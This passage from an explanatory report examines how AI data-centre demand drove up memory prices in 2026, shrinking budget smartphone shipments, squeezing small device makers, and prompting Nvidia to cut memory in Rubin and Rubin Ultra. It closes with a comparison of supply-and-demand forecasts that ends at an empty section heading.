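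In June 2026 Carl Pei, the chief executive of the British phone maker Nothing, said memory made up more than half of a smartphone's hardware cost, according to TechSpot's *Nothing CEO warns memory costs now exceed 50% of smartphone's hardware bill*. In September Raymond van Eck, who runs Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones, said the share was almost 60% for phones that cost around $400. Fairphone's own phones cost more, so he was not referring to them, though the Tom's Hardware headline *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* could suggest that he was.

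Before the price rise, memory made up an estimated 25% of the cost of parts. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, found that memory costs had risen by about 350% in a year, to 4.5 times their earlier level. If memory now accounts for $60 of every $100 of parts, the same memory cost about $13 in 2025. Assuming the other parts cost $40 in both years, the whole bill has nearly doubled, from $53 to $100. Other important components have also become more expensive, so memory's earlier share may have been slightly higher.

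The table applies the same 4.5-fold increase to two imaginary phones.

| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price, 2025 | $150 | $1,000 |
| Memory, 2025 | $25 | $60 |
| Other parts, both years | $75 | $400 |
| Memory's share of parts, 2025 | 25% | 13% |
| Memory, 2026 | $112.50 | $270 |
| Memory's share of parts, 2026 | 60% | 40% |
| Extra cost as a share of the 2025 shop price | 58% | 21% |

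The parts for the cheap phone now cost $187.50, more than the phone sold for in 2025. Its maker has to raise the price by more than half or stop making it. The parts for the expensive phone cost $670, so its maker could keep the price at $1,000 and still cover them, but with much less left for other costs and profit.

### Why the cheapest models suffer most

Even a very cheap phone needs enough memory to run Android and a few apps. In the example, the expensive phone costs almost seven times as much as the cheap one, but its memory costs only 2.4 times as much.

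Cutting the memory doesn't solve the problem for the cheap phone either. With half the memory, its parts would still cost $131, 31% more than in 2025, and the phone might barely work. The expensive phone has more memory to cut. Going from 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage to 8 GB and 128 GB would save its maker between $90 and $135, and many buyers would hardly notice.

Companies that specialise in cheap Android phones already had very thin profit margins (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). Their customers are also less able to pay higher prices than buyers of premium phones, who in the United States and Britain can often spread the cost over a long period without interest. Over two years, an extra $210 comes to less than $9 a month.

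Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025. Popal and colleagues found that shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had called this part of the market permanently uneconomical because they did not expect memory prices to return to their earlier level.

Some brands cancelled phones before they went on sale. Johnston (2026) reported on 1 July in *AI is officially starting to kill budget phones* that one of these was the CMF Phone 3 Pro, from Nothing's budget brand. Other brands raised prices, as Xiaomi did, or sold fewer models and focused on their most important countries.

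Three weeks later, handset makers still hoped to keep the year's fall in worldwide shipments below 10%, according to *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026). This was too optimistic, as third-quarter shipments were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall IDC has recorded for any quarter. Samsung and Apple gained market share, while Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, which depend more on cheap phones, lost it.

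### IDC's December forecast

On 2 December 2026, IDC predicted that phone and PC sales would keep falling in 2027. The table combines figures from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) and 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The 2025 figures for PCs and the average phone price are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

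| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | – | About 180 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

In 2026 the average phone price rises by 28.7%, while shipments of phones and PCs each fall by about 14%. IDC had previously expected 285 million phones under $200 in 2027. Gangwar gives the year for that figure as 2026, but the other two reports give 2027.

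IDC blames demand from AI data centres for the shortage. It estimates that supply agreements and fixed AI orders already take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. Some of that half may go to phone makers, since they can sign supply agreements too. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

#### Where the cheap phones go

According to these figures, shipments of phones under $200 will fall by about 353 million in two years, but total shipments will fall by only 314 million. Shipments of phones at $200 or more must therefore rise, from about 735 million to 773 million. Some of the decline in cheap phones will come from price increases, since a model that goes from $180 to $220 leaves the under-$200 group even if just as many people buy it.

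The average price also rises because cheap phones make up a smaller share of sales. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025 and no phone changed its price, selling so few of them would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585. That is more than half of the increase IDC expects by 2027. The true effect is probably smaller, because this calculation treats a cheap phone whose price has risen past $200 as a different phone. Since the shift in sales accounts for part of the increase, someone replacing a phone with a similar one should expect a smaller increase than the average suggests. IDC expects the major brands to raise prices by 10–30%.

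According to GeekRadar, IDC forecasts that phone shipments in 2027 will fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 4.5% in Western Europe. Android phones account for about nine-tenths of the worldwide fall, while iPhone shipments should drop by just 2.8%.

#### How the forecast changed

A year earlier, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a fall of up to 5.2% in smartphone shipments, according to Slashdot's *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. In February IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall 12.9% in 2026 and grow 1.9% in 2027. By August it expected them to fall 16.7% in 2026.

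IDC's December forecast, a 14% fall in 2026, is about 34 million phones higher than its August forecast, but IDC also cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. Part of this may be shipments moving from 2027 to 2026. IDC counts phones when they enter distribution, so its totals include phones that shops haven't sold yet. In October, it noted that some makers had raised production plans because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027. Phones made early for that reason would raise the 2026 total and reduce what shops need to order in 2027.

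Counterpoint's forecast of 25 November is less pessimistic than IDC's. It predicts that shipments will fall 6% in 2027 and grow 6% in 2028. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, that would mean about 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's figures imply 75 and 78 for the same years.

Even the larger fall in phone shipments estimated by IDC would free only a limited amount of DRAM. If each of the 314 million lost phones had 4 GB, they would have needed about 1.26 billion GB. An Nvidia Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM, which takes roughly as much wafer area as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 216 of those phones. Losing a quarter of the world's phone shipments would therefore free enough wafers to supply the HBM for about 1.5 million accelerators.

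### Fairphone, Jolla and Framework

On 16 September Reuters published interviews with the heads of three small device makers. All three said that getting enough chips was a bigger problem than paying for them, according to IT之家's *存储芯片短缺预计持续至2027年，低端数码设备市场承压* (2026). Van Eck said that a company could not compete without an allocation, the quantity a supplier agrees to sell it.

Fairphone had not raised its prices. In August it released an updated phone, the Gen 6+, for €649, slightly more than the previous model, according to Telecompaper's *Fairphone updates Gen 6 phone with more memory, new processor*. The phone had 12 GB of DRAM, more than any earlier Fairphone, while other brands were cutting memory. Fairphone promises software updates until at least 2033, and a phone with little memory might not run the software of the 2030s well. A maker can also spend more on memory in a €649 phone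 than in the $400 phones van Eck was describing.

Jolla, a Finnish phone maker founded by former Nokia engineers, offered customers extra memory as a paid upgrade. It usually buys DRAM and storage in a single package. The price of that package rose until the end of March and then levelled off, although in the spring the market had expected it to double again by autumn. Contract prices for DRAM kept rising over the same months, so Jolla may have been paying closer to the spot price, which had risen earlier. Its chief executive, Sami Pienimäki, expects supply to return to normal in 2028.

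Framework, the American laptop maker, cannot afford to buy large stocks. Instead it places non-cancellable orders far in advance, without knowing the final price, the delivery date or how many chips will arrive. If it ordered 10,000 modules expecting to pay $200 each and the price turned out to be $260, it would owe an extra $600,000. Double ordering is risky because Framework has to pay for everything the supplier delivers.

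Framework's memory comes in removable modules, so customers can also reuse modules from an old laptop. Most phones have their memory soldered to the board, so their owners can't do this.

### Small computers and games consoles

Raspberry Pi, a British company, makes credit-card-sized computers for hobbyists and industrial equipment. It raised the price of its Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory from $120 to $145 in December 2025 and to $205 in February 2026, 71% more than in November. It also introduced a 1 GB version for $45 and left that price unchanged in February, so customers whose programs needed little memory could avoid most of the increase.

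Also in February, the American games company Valve said that memory and storage shortages would sometimes leave its handheld console, the Steam Deck, out of stock in some regions. It had planned to announce the price and launch date of a new console, the Steam Machine, by then, but had to reconsider both. Games consoles are hard to redesign with less memory because developers write games for a fixed amount.

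### Why Apple gets chips before Fairphone

Apple and Samsung had agreements that secured components up to 24 months ahead, according to Slashdot's summary of IDC's December 2025 analysis. They had therefore arranged much of their 2026 supply before prices rose steeply. Apple has used its buying power this way for years, according to WinFuture's *Speicherkrise* (2026). Samsung also makes memory itself.

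A memory maker has good reasons to serve such customers first. One contract with Apple can fill a production line for months, and Apple is very likely to pay and to order again. Selling the same number of chips to hundreds of small companies means hundreds of negotiations and credit checks. When memory makers ration supply, distributors get fewer chips, and the small companies that rely on them have to compete for those chips. Purism, an extreme case, was buying chips five at a time in November.

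Small companies also lack the cash to stockpile memory. If memory now costs $150 per phone, a company that sells 100,000 phones a year would need $7.5 million for six months of stock, compared with about $1.7 million at 2025 prices. A bank might hesitate to lend the difference because the chips could lose much of their value if prices fell.

Phone makers of all sizes had trouble with supply. Early in the year, they faced tighter allocation of LPDDR than at any time in the past decade, according to ICT Business' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*.

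### What a redesign costs

A company that can't get one kind of memory may be able to use another, but usually has to change the circuit board. Jolla developed two versions of its main board, one for a package that combines DRAM and storage and one for separate chips, so it can build phones with whichever it can get.

The separate chips need different positions and wiring. Engineers have to lay out the board again, order prototypes and check that signals between the processor and memory stay reliable when the phone is hot or cold. They may also have to repeat some radio tests, because a new layout can affect the antennas. Each round of prototypes takes weeks, so the process can easily last several months.

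Moving to an older type of memory can be even harder. A processor works only with the memory types it was designed to support, and many recent phone processors do not support LPDDR4X, the generation before LPDDR5. To use LPDDR4X in a phone with one of these processors, the phone maker would also have to switch to a different processor and change much of the phone's software.

These costs are much harder for a small company to recover. If a second board costs $500,000 to develop, that adds $10 to each phone for a company that sells 50,000, but only one cent for a company that sells 50 million.

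Buying from unfamiliar suppliers requires more testing. Jolla stress-tests samples from every delivery to make sure the chips are new, because dealers in refurbished chips appear whenever prices soar, Pienimäki said. Refurbished flash may already have used up much of its lifespan.

Testing a sample can miss a small number of bad chips. If 2% of a large delivery is refurbished and the tests always recognise such chips, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Jolla would need to test about 150 to raise that chance to 95%, which is a noticeable part of the delivery for a company that buys a few thousand chips at a time.

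Cheap phones could get some relief in 2027. GeekRadar reported that on 3 December TrendForce said LPDDR4X and NAND prices could start falling earlier than expected in 2027, partly because phone makers had cut production. But a maker that has dropped its $150 phone would still have to order parts, book a production run and persuade shops to stock it again, so cheap phones would return some time after memory prices fell.

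## Effects on AI data centres and GPU designs

AI companies could afford memory at prices that drove cheap phones off the market, but higher memory prices probably caused about a third of the growth in their capital spending in 2026. By August, Nvidia was testing a future accelerator with as little as a fifth of the memory it had announced. Even so, there is little sign that the shortage slowed data centre construction in 2026.

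### Memory in the cost of an AI server

Nvidia sells many of its Rubin accelerators in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 Vera CPUs. Bernstein expected the rack to cost $9.1 million, with HBM4 at $53 per gigabyte, according to a headline carried by Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Each accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4, so the rack's HBM4 would cost about $1.1 million, or 12% of the rack's expected price.

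The CPUs can together have another 54 TB of LPDDR5X. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis expected in April 2026 that LPDDR5 would pass $10 per gigabyte on the open market that quarter. At $10, the LPDDR5X would cost $540,000 and bring memory's share of the rack's cost to 18%, excluding SSDs.

Bernstein's HBM price may be too high. It equals $6.63 per gigabit, while TrendForce forecasts at most $5.50 for HBM4 in 2027. At TrendForce's average HBM price for 2026, the rack's HBM would cost only $277,000. Still, *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Memory Bill Doubles Grace Blackwell’s* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that memory costs twice as much in a Vera Rubin rack as in one from Nvidia's previous generation, Grace Blackwell.

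Memory makes up a much larger share of the cost of an ordinary server, which has no expensive accelerators. For example, in a server with 1,024 GB of DDR5 and $8,000 worth of other parts, the memory would cost about $12,700 at the September spot price of $1.55 per gigabit, or 61% of the total.

### Memory in capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts for the whole year total $720–740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

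Estimates of memory's share of this spending differ widely. In April, SemiAnalysis put it at 30% for 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. In August, TrendForce estimated 47% for a group of large cloud companies.

In a third estimate, analysts at the bank RBC expected the companies' memory spending to rise by $130 billion in 2026, about 45% of the total growth in capital spending, according to Briefly's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*. That implies total growth of about $289 billion. If RBC's group spends $730 billion in 2026, it spent about $441 billion in 2025. If a tenth of the 2025 spending went on memory, memory's share in 2026 would be about 24%.

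TrendForce's 47% is hard to fit with other figures. Google said about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centres and the rest to servers and networking equipment. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter (Chen, 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*). If a fifth of Nvidia's revenue pays for memory, about 21 of those cents go to other parts and profit. Subtracting these and 35 cents for data centres leaves 44 cents of each dollar for memory and everything else, including CPUs, custom chips and other companies' networking equipment.

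For the four largest spenders, a share between a quarter and a third seems more likely than almost half, though Google may not be typical and TrendForce's group may include companies that spend less on buildings.

#### TrendForce's forecast for 2027

TrendForce expects memory's share of cloud companies' capital spending to reach 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If spending in 2025 was 100 units, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall about 9% during a building boom, from 105 units in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

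That seems unlikely, and TrendForce itself expects buyers to respond. They could raise their budgets again, which would lower memory's share, or put less memory in each system.

### Higher prices or more machines

RBC attributed about $98 billion of the $130 billion increase in memory spending to higher prices. That $98 billion is a third of the growth in total capital spending. Based on the figures above, total capital spending would grow by 66% in 2026 with the price rises and by 43% without them.

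Even 43% may overstate the growth in equipment, because other prices rose too. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by up to 20% by the end of the year, largely because of memory. But newer accelerators do more calculations per dollar, so computing capacity can grow faster than spending.

The companies themselves say that higher prices contributed to their spending, though they give few figures. In spring 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, blamed higher component costs, "particularly memory pricing", for most of an increase in the company's spending forecast, index.vn reported. Microsoft linked about $25 billion of its projected $190 billion in spending, or 13%, to component costs, but that figure covers all components, not only memory.

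Long-term agreements with price ceilings may limit the rise in memory costs. Fitzgerald reported that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, but these cover much more than memory.

Zuhair argued in *Hyperscalers Are ‘Scratching Their Heads’ with Rising Memory Costs* that Nvidia was in a better position than its customers. Cloud companies had little choice but to pay the going price for server memory, whereas Nvidia had privileged access to supply and could pass on its costs. TrendForce expects higher memory prices to give Nvidia a justification for charging more.

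### Rubin's lower bandwidth

Nvidia has confirmed one change to an accelerator already on sale, a reduction in Rubin's memory bandwidth. It announced 22 TB per second, but its datasheet now gives 19.2 TB per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Memory capacity is still 288 GB. The reductions were larger for a server with eight Rubin accelerators, which lost 26% of its bandwidth and 300 GB of its memory.

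When a model spends nearly all its time reading memory, generating each token takes about 15% longer with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second than with 22 TB per second. Some guides still listed the old figure of 22 in mid-November.

Nvidia reportedly lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth target, probably because the HBM4 was too slow rather than because too few chips were available. Suppliers had trouble reaching the original target, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Speed and supply are related, because more of the finished stacks pass their tests when the speed requirement is lower. But Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between accelerators, by 17%, which a memory shortage can't explain.

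### Less memory for Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, was supposed to have up to 1 TB of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. On 4 August 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to consider HBM4 and shorter stacks, with eight dies instead of twelve. TrendForce said this was because memory makers would have too few wafers for HBM in 2027, and because twelve-die HBM4E might not pass its tests or reach good yields in time.

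Days later, The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, citing three people with direct knowledge of the trial. Some had only 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, less than the 288 GB in Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Kwon (2026) wrote in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정* that Nvidia had not yet fixed the final specification or price. Wang (2026) wrote in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that by 8 September Nvidia was reportedly moving towards eight-die HBM stacks.

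The smallest version's capacity matches eight stacks of eight 3 GB HBM4 dies. Nvidia's original design had sixteen stacks and four processor dies, but Wccftech noted that the Rubin Ultra chips on display at the GTC conference in March looked more like a design with eight stacks and two processor dies. If so, part of the memory reduction comes from making each accelerator smaller, and memory per processor die would fall by half or a little more, rather than by three-quarters.

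#### Why shorter stacks can make sense

Adding dies to an HBM stack increases its capacity but has little effect on its bandwidth, because the number of data lines stays the same. Suppose Nvidia can get 9,600 HBM dies and puts eight stacks in each accelerator. It can build 100 accelerators with twelve dies per stack, or 150 with eight. Shorter stacks also fail less often. If 85% of the eight-die stacks and 78% of the twelve-die stacks survive assembly, using the shorter stacks yields 63% more accelerators from the same number of dies.

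Ignoring those losses, the 150 accelerators have the same total memory as the 100, but 50% more bandwidth and processing power. A large AI service that spreads its model over many accelerators could therefore handle about as many conversations at once and answer them faster. A customer who can use only a few accelerators would be worse off, because the model's weights would take up a larger share of each one's memory.

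The larger group of accelerators also needs much more electricity. Shorter stacks help only if buyers have power and space for the extra machines, so Nvidia's interest in this design suggests it expects memory to run out before power or space in 2027. Nvidia also earns more by selling more accelerators, though TrendForce believes Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer, with volume second.

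### Which changes are confirmed

| Change | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin bandwidth cut from 22 to 19.2 TB per second | Confirmed in Nvidia's datasheet | Nexithon Technologies |
| LPDDR5X modules in Vera Rubin halved | Reported by named analysts | TrendForce |
| Less HBM in Rubin Ultra | Reported by named analysts and unnamed insiders; not final | TrendForce, The Information |
| Rubin Ultra's rack delayed from 2027 to 2028 | Reported by named analysts | SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware |
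| Less HBM in cloud companies' own AI chips | Reported by named analysts; under evaluation | TrendForce |
| Smaller memory modules in servers, first half of 2026 | Reported by named analysts | TrendForce |
| Rubin delayed by its heat spreader | Rumoured | Wccftech |

When Tom's Hardware asked about the delay to Rubin Ultra's rack, Nvidia replied that its "roadmap is intact" but did not say whether the rack was late.

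TrendForce said some cloud companies might put less HBM in their own chips, but did not name them. It also mentioned the more radical option of building a single model into a chip's circuits. Such a chip would not need to fetch the model's weights from DRAM, but its owner could not load a different model.

AMD's announced specification for the MI455X still lists 432 GB of memory. Wccftech placed the next generation, the MI500, in the second half of 2027, but that date is a rumour.

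Another way to save HBM is to use a different kind of DRAM. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. According to SemiAnalysis, GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, and Nvidia chose this design because HBM was taking up a growing share of chip costs. CPX suits prefill much better than decode because it has only about a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth and prefill depends more on calculation.

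If AI companies bought many such accelerators, they would compete with gamers for GDDR7. Gamers were already worried about supply. In December 2025 a rumour spread that Nvidia would make 30–40% fewer GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards in the first half of 2026, a figure Nvidia did not confirm.

### Power, buildings, packaging and money

In August 2026 the research company GlobalData said that AI companies lacked other semiconductors and power as well as memory, according to *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race* (Davison, 2026).

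A 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin accelerators would hold 11 petabytes (11 million GB) of HBM4, according to Nvidia figures that ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference. That is about 38,000 accelerators. TrendForce expected SK Hynix to ship 4 billion gigabits (500 petabytes) of HBM4 in 2026, enough for about 4.5 gigawatts of such data centres. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One supplier's HBM4 for one year could therefore fill many new data centres, and finding several gigawatts of electricity for them would also be difficult.

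Building delays seem to have held Microsoft back more than memory did in the third quarter. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that its capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Microsoft also cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because of delays in capacity from outside companies, which probably means data centres that others were building for it. None of the other three lowered its forecast.

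Amazon's chief executive said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than 6,000 a day (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Sales at its cloud division grew by 39%, the fastest rate in nearly five years. A severe memory shortage would make it hard to keep installing chips at that pace, though Amazon might have installed even more if memory had been plentiful.

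Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its HBM, can cause delays even when memory is available. The first design of Rubin's heat spreader is rumoured to have warped too much in volume production. TrendForce reported that SK Hynix cut its HBM4 shipments because Rubin was late. If so, finished memory may have sat unused for a while because processors were not ready.

The cash the four companies had left after capital spending also fell, to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier, Fitzgerald found. That is less than the $98 billion that RBC attributes to higher memory prices. Higher memory prices bring the companies closer to having to borrow more or build less, and a fall in AI spending would affect the memory market far more than any change in chip design. In July, however, Bank of America expected large cloud companies to have no trouble raising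 money, and forecast that their capital spending would grow from $851 billion in 2026 to $1.15 trillion in 2027, Yang and Li reported.

### New computing capacity doubles every nine months

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown after 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

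Growth did not clearly slow as the memory shortage worsened in the first half of 2026, probably because AI companies had secured much of their HBM in advance and could outbid other buyers for ordinary DRAM. This suggests that memory was not the main limit on growth in that period.

TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to rise by 50–60% in 2027, much more slowly than Epoch's figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in computing. Computing could still grow at Epoch's rate if each gigabyte of new HBM supported about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.55).

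Nvidia has recently done better than that. Rubin has 1.5 times as much memory as the B200 and is about five times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, according to Peterson's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture*. Computing per gigabyte therefore rose about 3.3-fold in two years, or 1.8-fold a year. On these figures, the expected supply of HBM would not prevent capacity from growing 2.5-fold in 2027, though the gain in computing per gigabyte is smaller for work that needs more precise numbers.

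However, computing capacity does not fully measure what AI companies can do with their machines, because an accelerator with less memory can do as many calculations per second but hold fewer conversations in memory. If Rubin Ultra ships with 192 GB, new computing capacity could keep doubling every nine months while the number of long conversations that AI services can handle grows much more slowly.

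## Forecasts of the gap between supply and demand from 2027

In September 2026, most forecasters expected memory supply to fall further behind demand in 2027. Some expected the shortage to continue in 2028, while others expected prices to collapse that year as new factories opened. By the end of November, several banks had cut their price forecasts for 2028.

### Predictions of a record shortage in 2027

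On 7 September KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, predicted that memory supply would be tighter in 2027 than ever before and that Samsung and SK Hynix could run out of chips to sell. It expected demand for DRAM and NAND, measured in bits, to grow over 10 percentage points faster than supply, according to Financial News' *Shares Down 38%, but There Will Be No Supply Next Year* (2026). TechRadar's *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage* relayed KB's warning to PC buyers on 10 September.

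KB based its forecast mainly on cloud companies' plans. It expected them to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, and memory's share of that spending to rise from 40% to 57%. Their spending on memory would then rise from about $325 billion to $741 billion. If memory prices rose by 40%, as KB forecast for DRAM in November, the companies could buy 63% more memory than in 2026.

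However, KB expected total supply to grow by only 18%. If AI data centres took half of all memory in 2026, everyone else would get 27% less in 2027 than in 2026. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall by only 11–13% in 2027, so each device would also have to contain less memory. KB's spending figures are probably somewhat too high.

Zafar (2026) reported in *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* that on 3 July UBS had forecast that demand would grow by 36.2% in 2027 and supply by 19.3%. If supply was already 6.3% below demand in 2026, as Gartner had forecast for DRAM, these growth rates would leave it 18% below in 2027. According to Yang and Li, UBS expected DRAM to remain undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028.

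The memory makers gave later dates for the end of the shortage. On 30 July, Samsung predicted that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix forecast that it would last until 2030. In July, Chey Tae-won said customers had asked the company for 60–100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026, Moon reported. Some of those requests may have been double orders.

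Three weeks before Chey first named 2030, Gartner forecast that DRAM supply would stay tight through 2030 and NAND supply through 2027 (Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*). It expected new capacity to bring no substantial relief before 2028. Gartner doesn't make memory chips, so its forecast is useful support for SK Hynix's date.

### Less than ten days of stock

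KB estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix each had less than ten days' worth of memory in stock in the third quarter of 2026. With so little in reserve, a power cut or contamination at one factory could delay deliveries almost immediately.

In October 2025, KB put average inventory at the three largest DRAM makers at less than three weeks, Asia Business Daily reported. Borecraft, a less reliable source, gave a figure of four weeks in May 2026, down from about 17. The estimates are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that the makers had used up most of their reserves.

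Makers can also deliver more than they produce by running down stocks. If they went from 21 days of stock to 10 within a year, they delivered about 3% more than they made. They can't do that again, so production growth of 20% in the following year would increase deliveries by only about 16.5%.

While memory makers' stocks were low, PC makers were trying to build up more than ten weeks of their own. Some of the chips had only moved from the sellers' warehouses to the buyers', so stocks were not necessarily low everywhere.

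### Predictions of a price collapse in 2028

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expected the industry to repeat its usual pattern, in which companies all expand while prices are high and open their factories at about the same time. He called it the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude", according to Fortune (2026). The new factories were due to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028.

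In May, Kyung Kye-hyun, an adviser to Samsung who used to run its chip division, gave a similar date, predicting that Chinese expansion would make prices fall sharply in the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028 (SamMobile, 2026). Wang (2026) reported that by 21 July the possibility of a glut had stalled a rally in memory shares.

Counterpoint named 2028 as the likely turning point in its March report, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026). Its research director, MS Hwang, later told an interviewer that a fall in AI capital spending was the "ultimate risk" to memory prices (Webull). Spending could fall before the new factories open.

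Bernstein expected SK Hynix's average DRAM price to peak at the end of 2027 and decline in 2028. PC Gamer (2026) gives the peak as $2.23 per gigabyte, but Bernstein probably meant per gigabit, since DDR5 already cost $1.55 per gigabit on the spot market in September.

A record shortage in 2027 would make a price collapse in 2028 more likely, because high prices encourage memory makers to build more capacity. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether supply will catch up in 2028 or the shortage will continue to 2029 or beyond.

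Sigmaintell, a Chinese research firm, disagreed with both. On 15 September it forecast that the gap would narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market would keep growing through 2028, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

### Forecasts current in September 2026

The table also includes forecasts from IDC (2026), TechInsights, and Daishin Securities, a South Korean brokerage whose forecast Financial News (2026) reported. Chey's supply figure comes from 조. A dash means the published account gives no figure or date.

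| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Supply growth, 2027 | Demand growth, 2027 | Size of gap | When the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 24 February | DRAM and NAND | – | – | – | NAND after 2027, DRAM after 2030 |
| Counterpoint | 2 March | Memory | – | – | – | Turning point in 2028 |
| Kyung Kye-hyun | May | Prices | – | – | – | Sharp price fall, late 2027 or early 2028 |
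| IDC | 22 June | Memory | – | – | – | After 2027 |
| UBS | 3 July | DRAM | 19.3% | 36.2% | – | Second quarter of 2028 at the earliest |
| Morgan Stanley | July | NAND | – | – | 15% in 2026, 9% in 2027 | After 2027 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK Group | July | Memory | Almost none | At least 50–60% | Wider in 2027 | After 2030 (SK Hynix) |
| Samsung | 30 July | Memory | – | – | Wider in 2027 | After 2028 |
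| KB Securities | 7 September | DRAM and NAND | – | Over 10 points above supply | Widest ever in 2027 | – |
| Daishin Securities | 9 September | Memory | – | – | Wider in 2027 | – |
| Sigmaintell | 15 September | Memory | – | – | Much narrower in 2027 | – |
| TechInsights | 21 September | Memory | – | – | – | Much later than a few quarters |

Only UBS and Chey gave growth rates for both supply and demand, and their figures differ widely. UBS's supply forecast is close to Micron's estimate of slightly more than 20%. Chey's supply forecast of "almost none" leaves out the gains from denser processes.

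### What the forecasters stand to gain

Forecasts of a long shortage help SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell long-term contracts. Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements when it made its forecast.

Module makers also benefit from rising prices, because the memory they already hold becomes more valuable. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that Gerry Chen, the general manager of Team Group, predicted a worse imbalance in 2027. Chen Li-bai, the chairman of Adata, another Taiwanese module maker, thought the DRAM shortage could last ten more years (TechSpot). This is by far the longest estimate, and he offered little evidence for it beyond his confidence in AI demand.

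KB and Daishin were both recommending shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, which had fallen by 38%. KB named them its top picks in the same note that predicted the record shortage, and Daishin's target prices were 107% and 72% above the market price. Brokerages earn money when clients trade, and a forecast of a shortage gives clients a reason to buy shares that have fallen.

Research firms such as Gartner, IDC, TrendForce and Counterpoint sell to both buyers and sellers of memory, so they have less reason to favour one side. They have some reason to make striking forecasts, because these attract attention to their reports. Kyung's prediction deserves extra weight because falling prices would hurt Samsung.

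### Revisions in October and November

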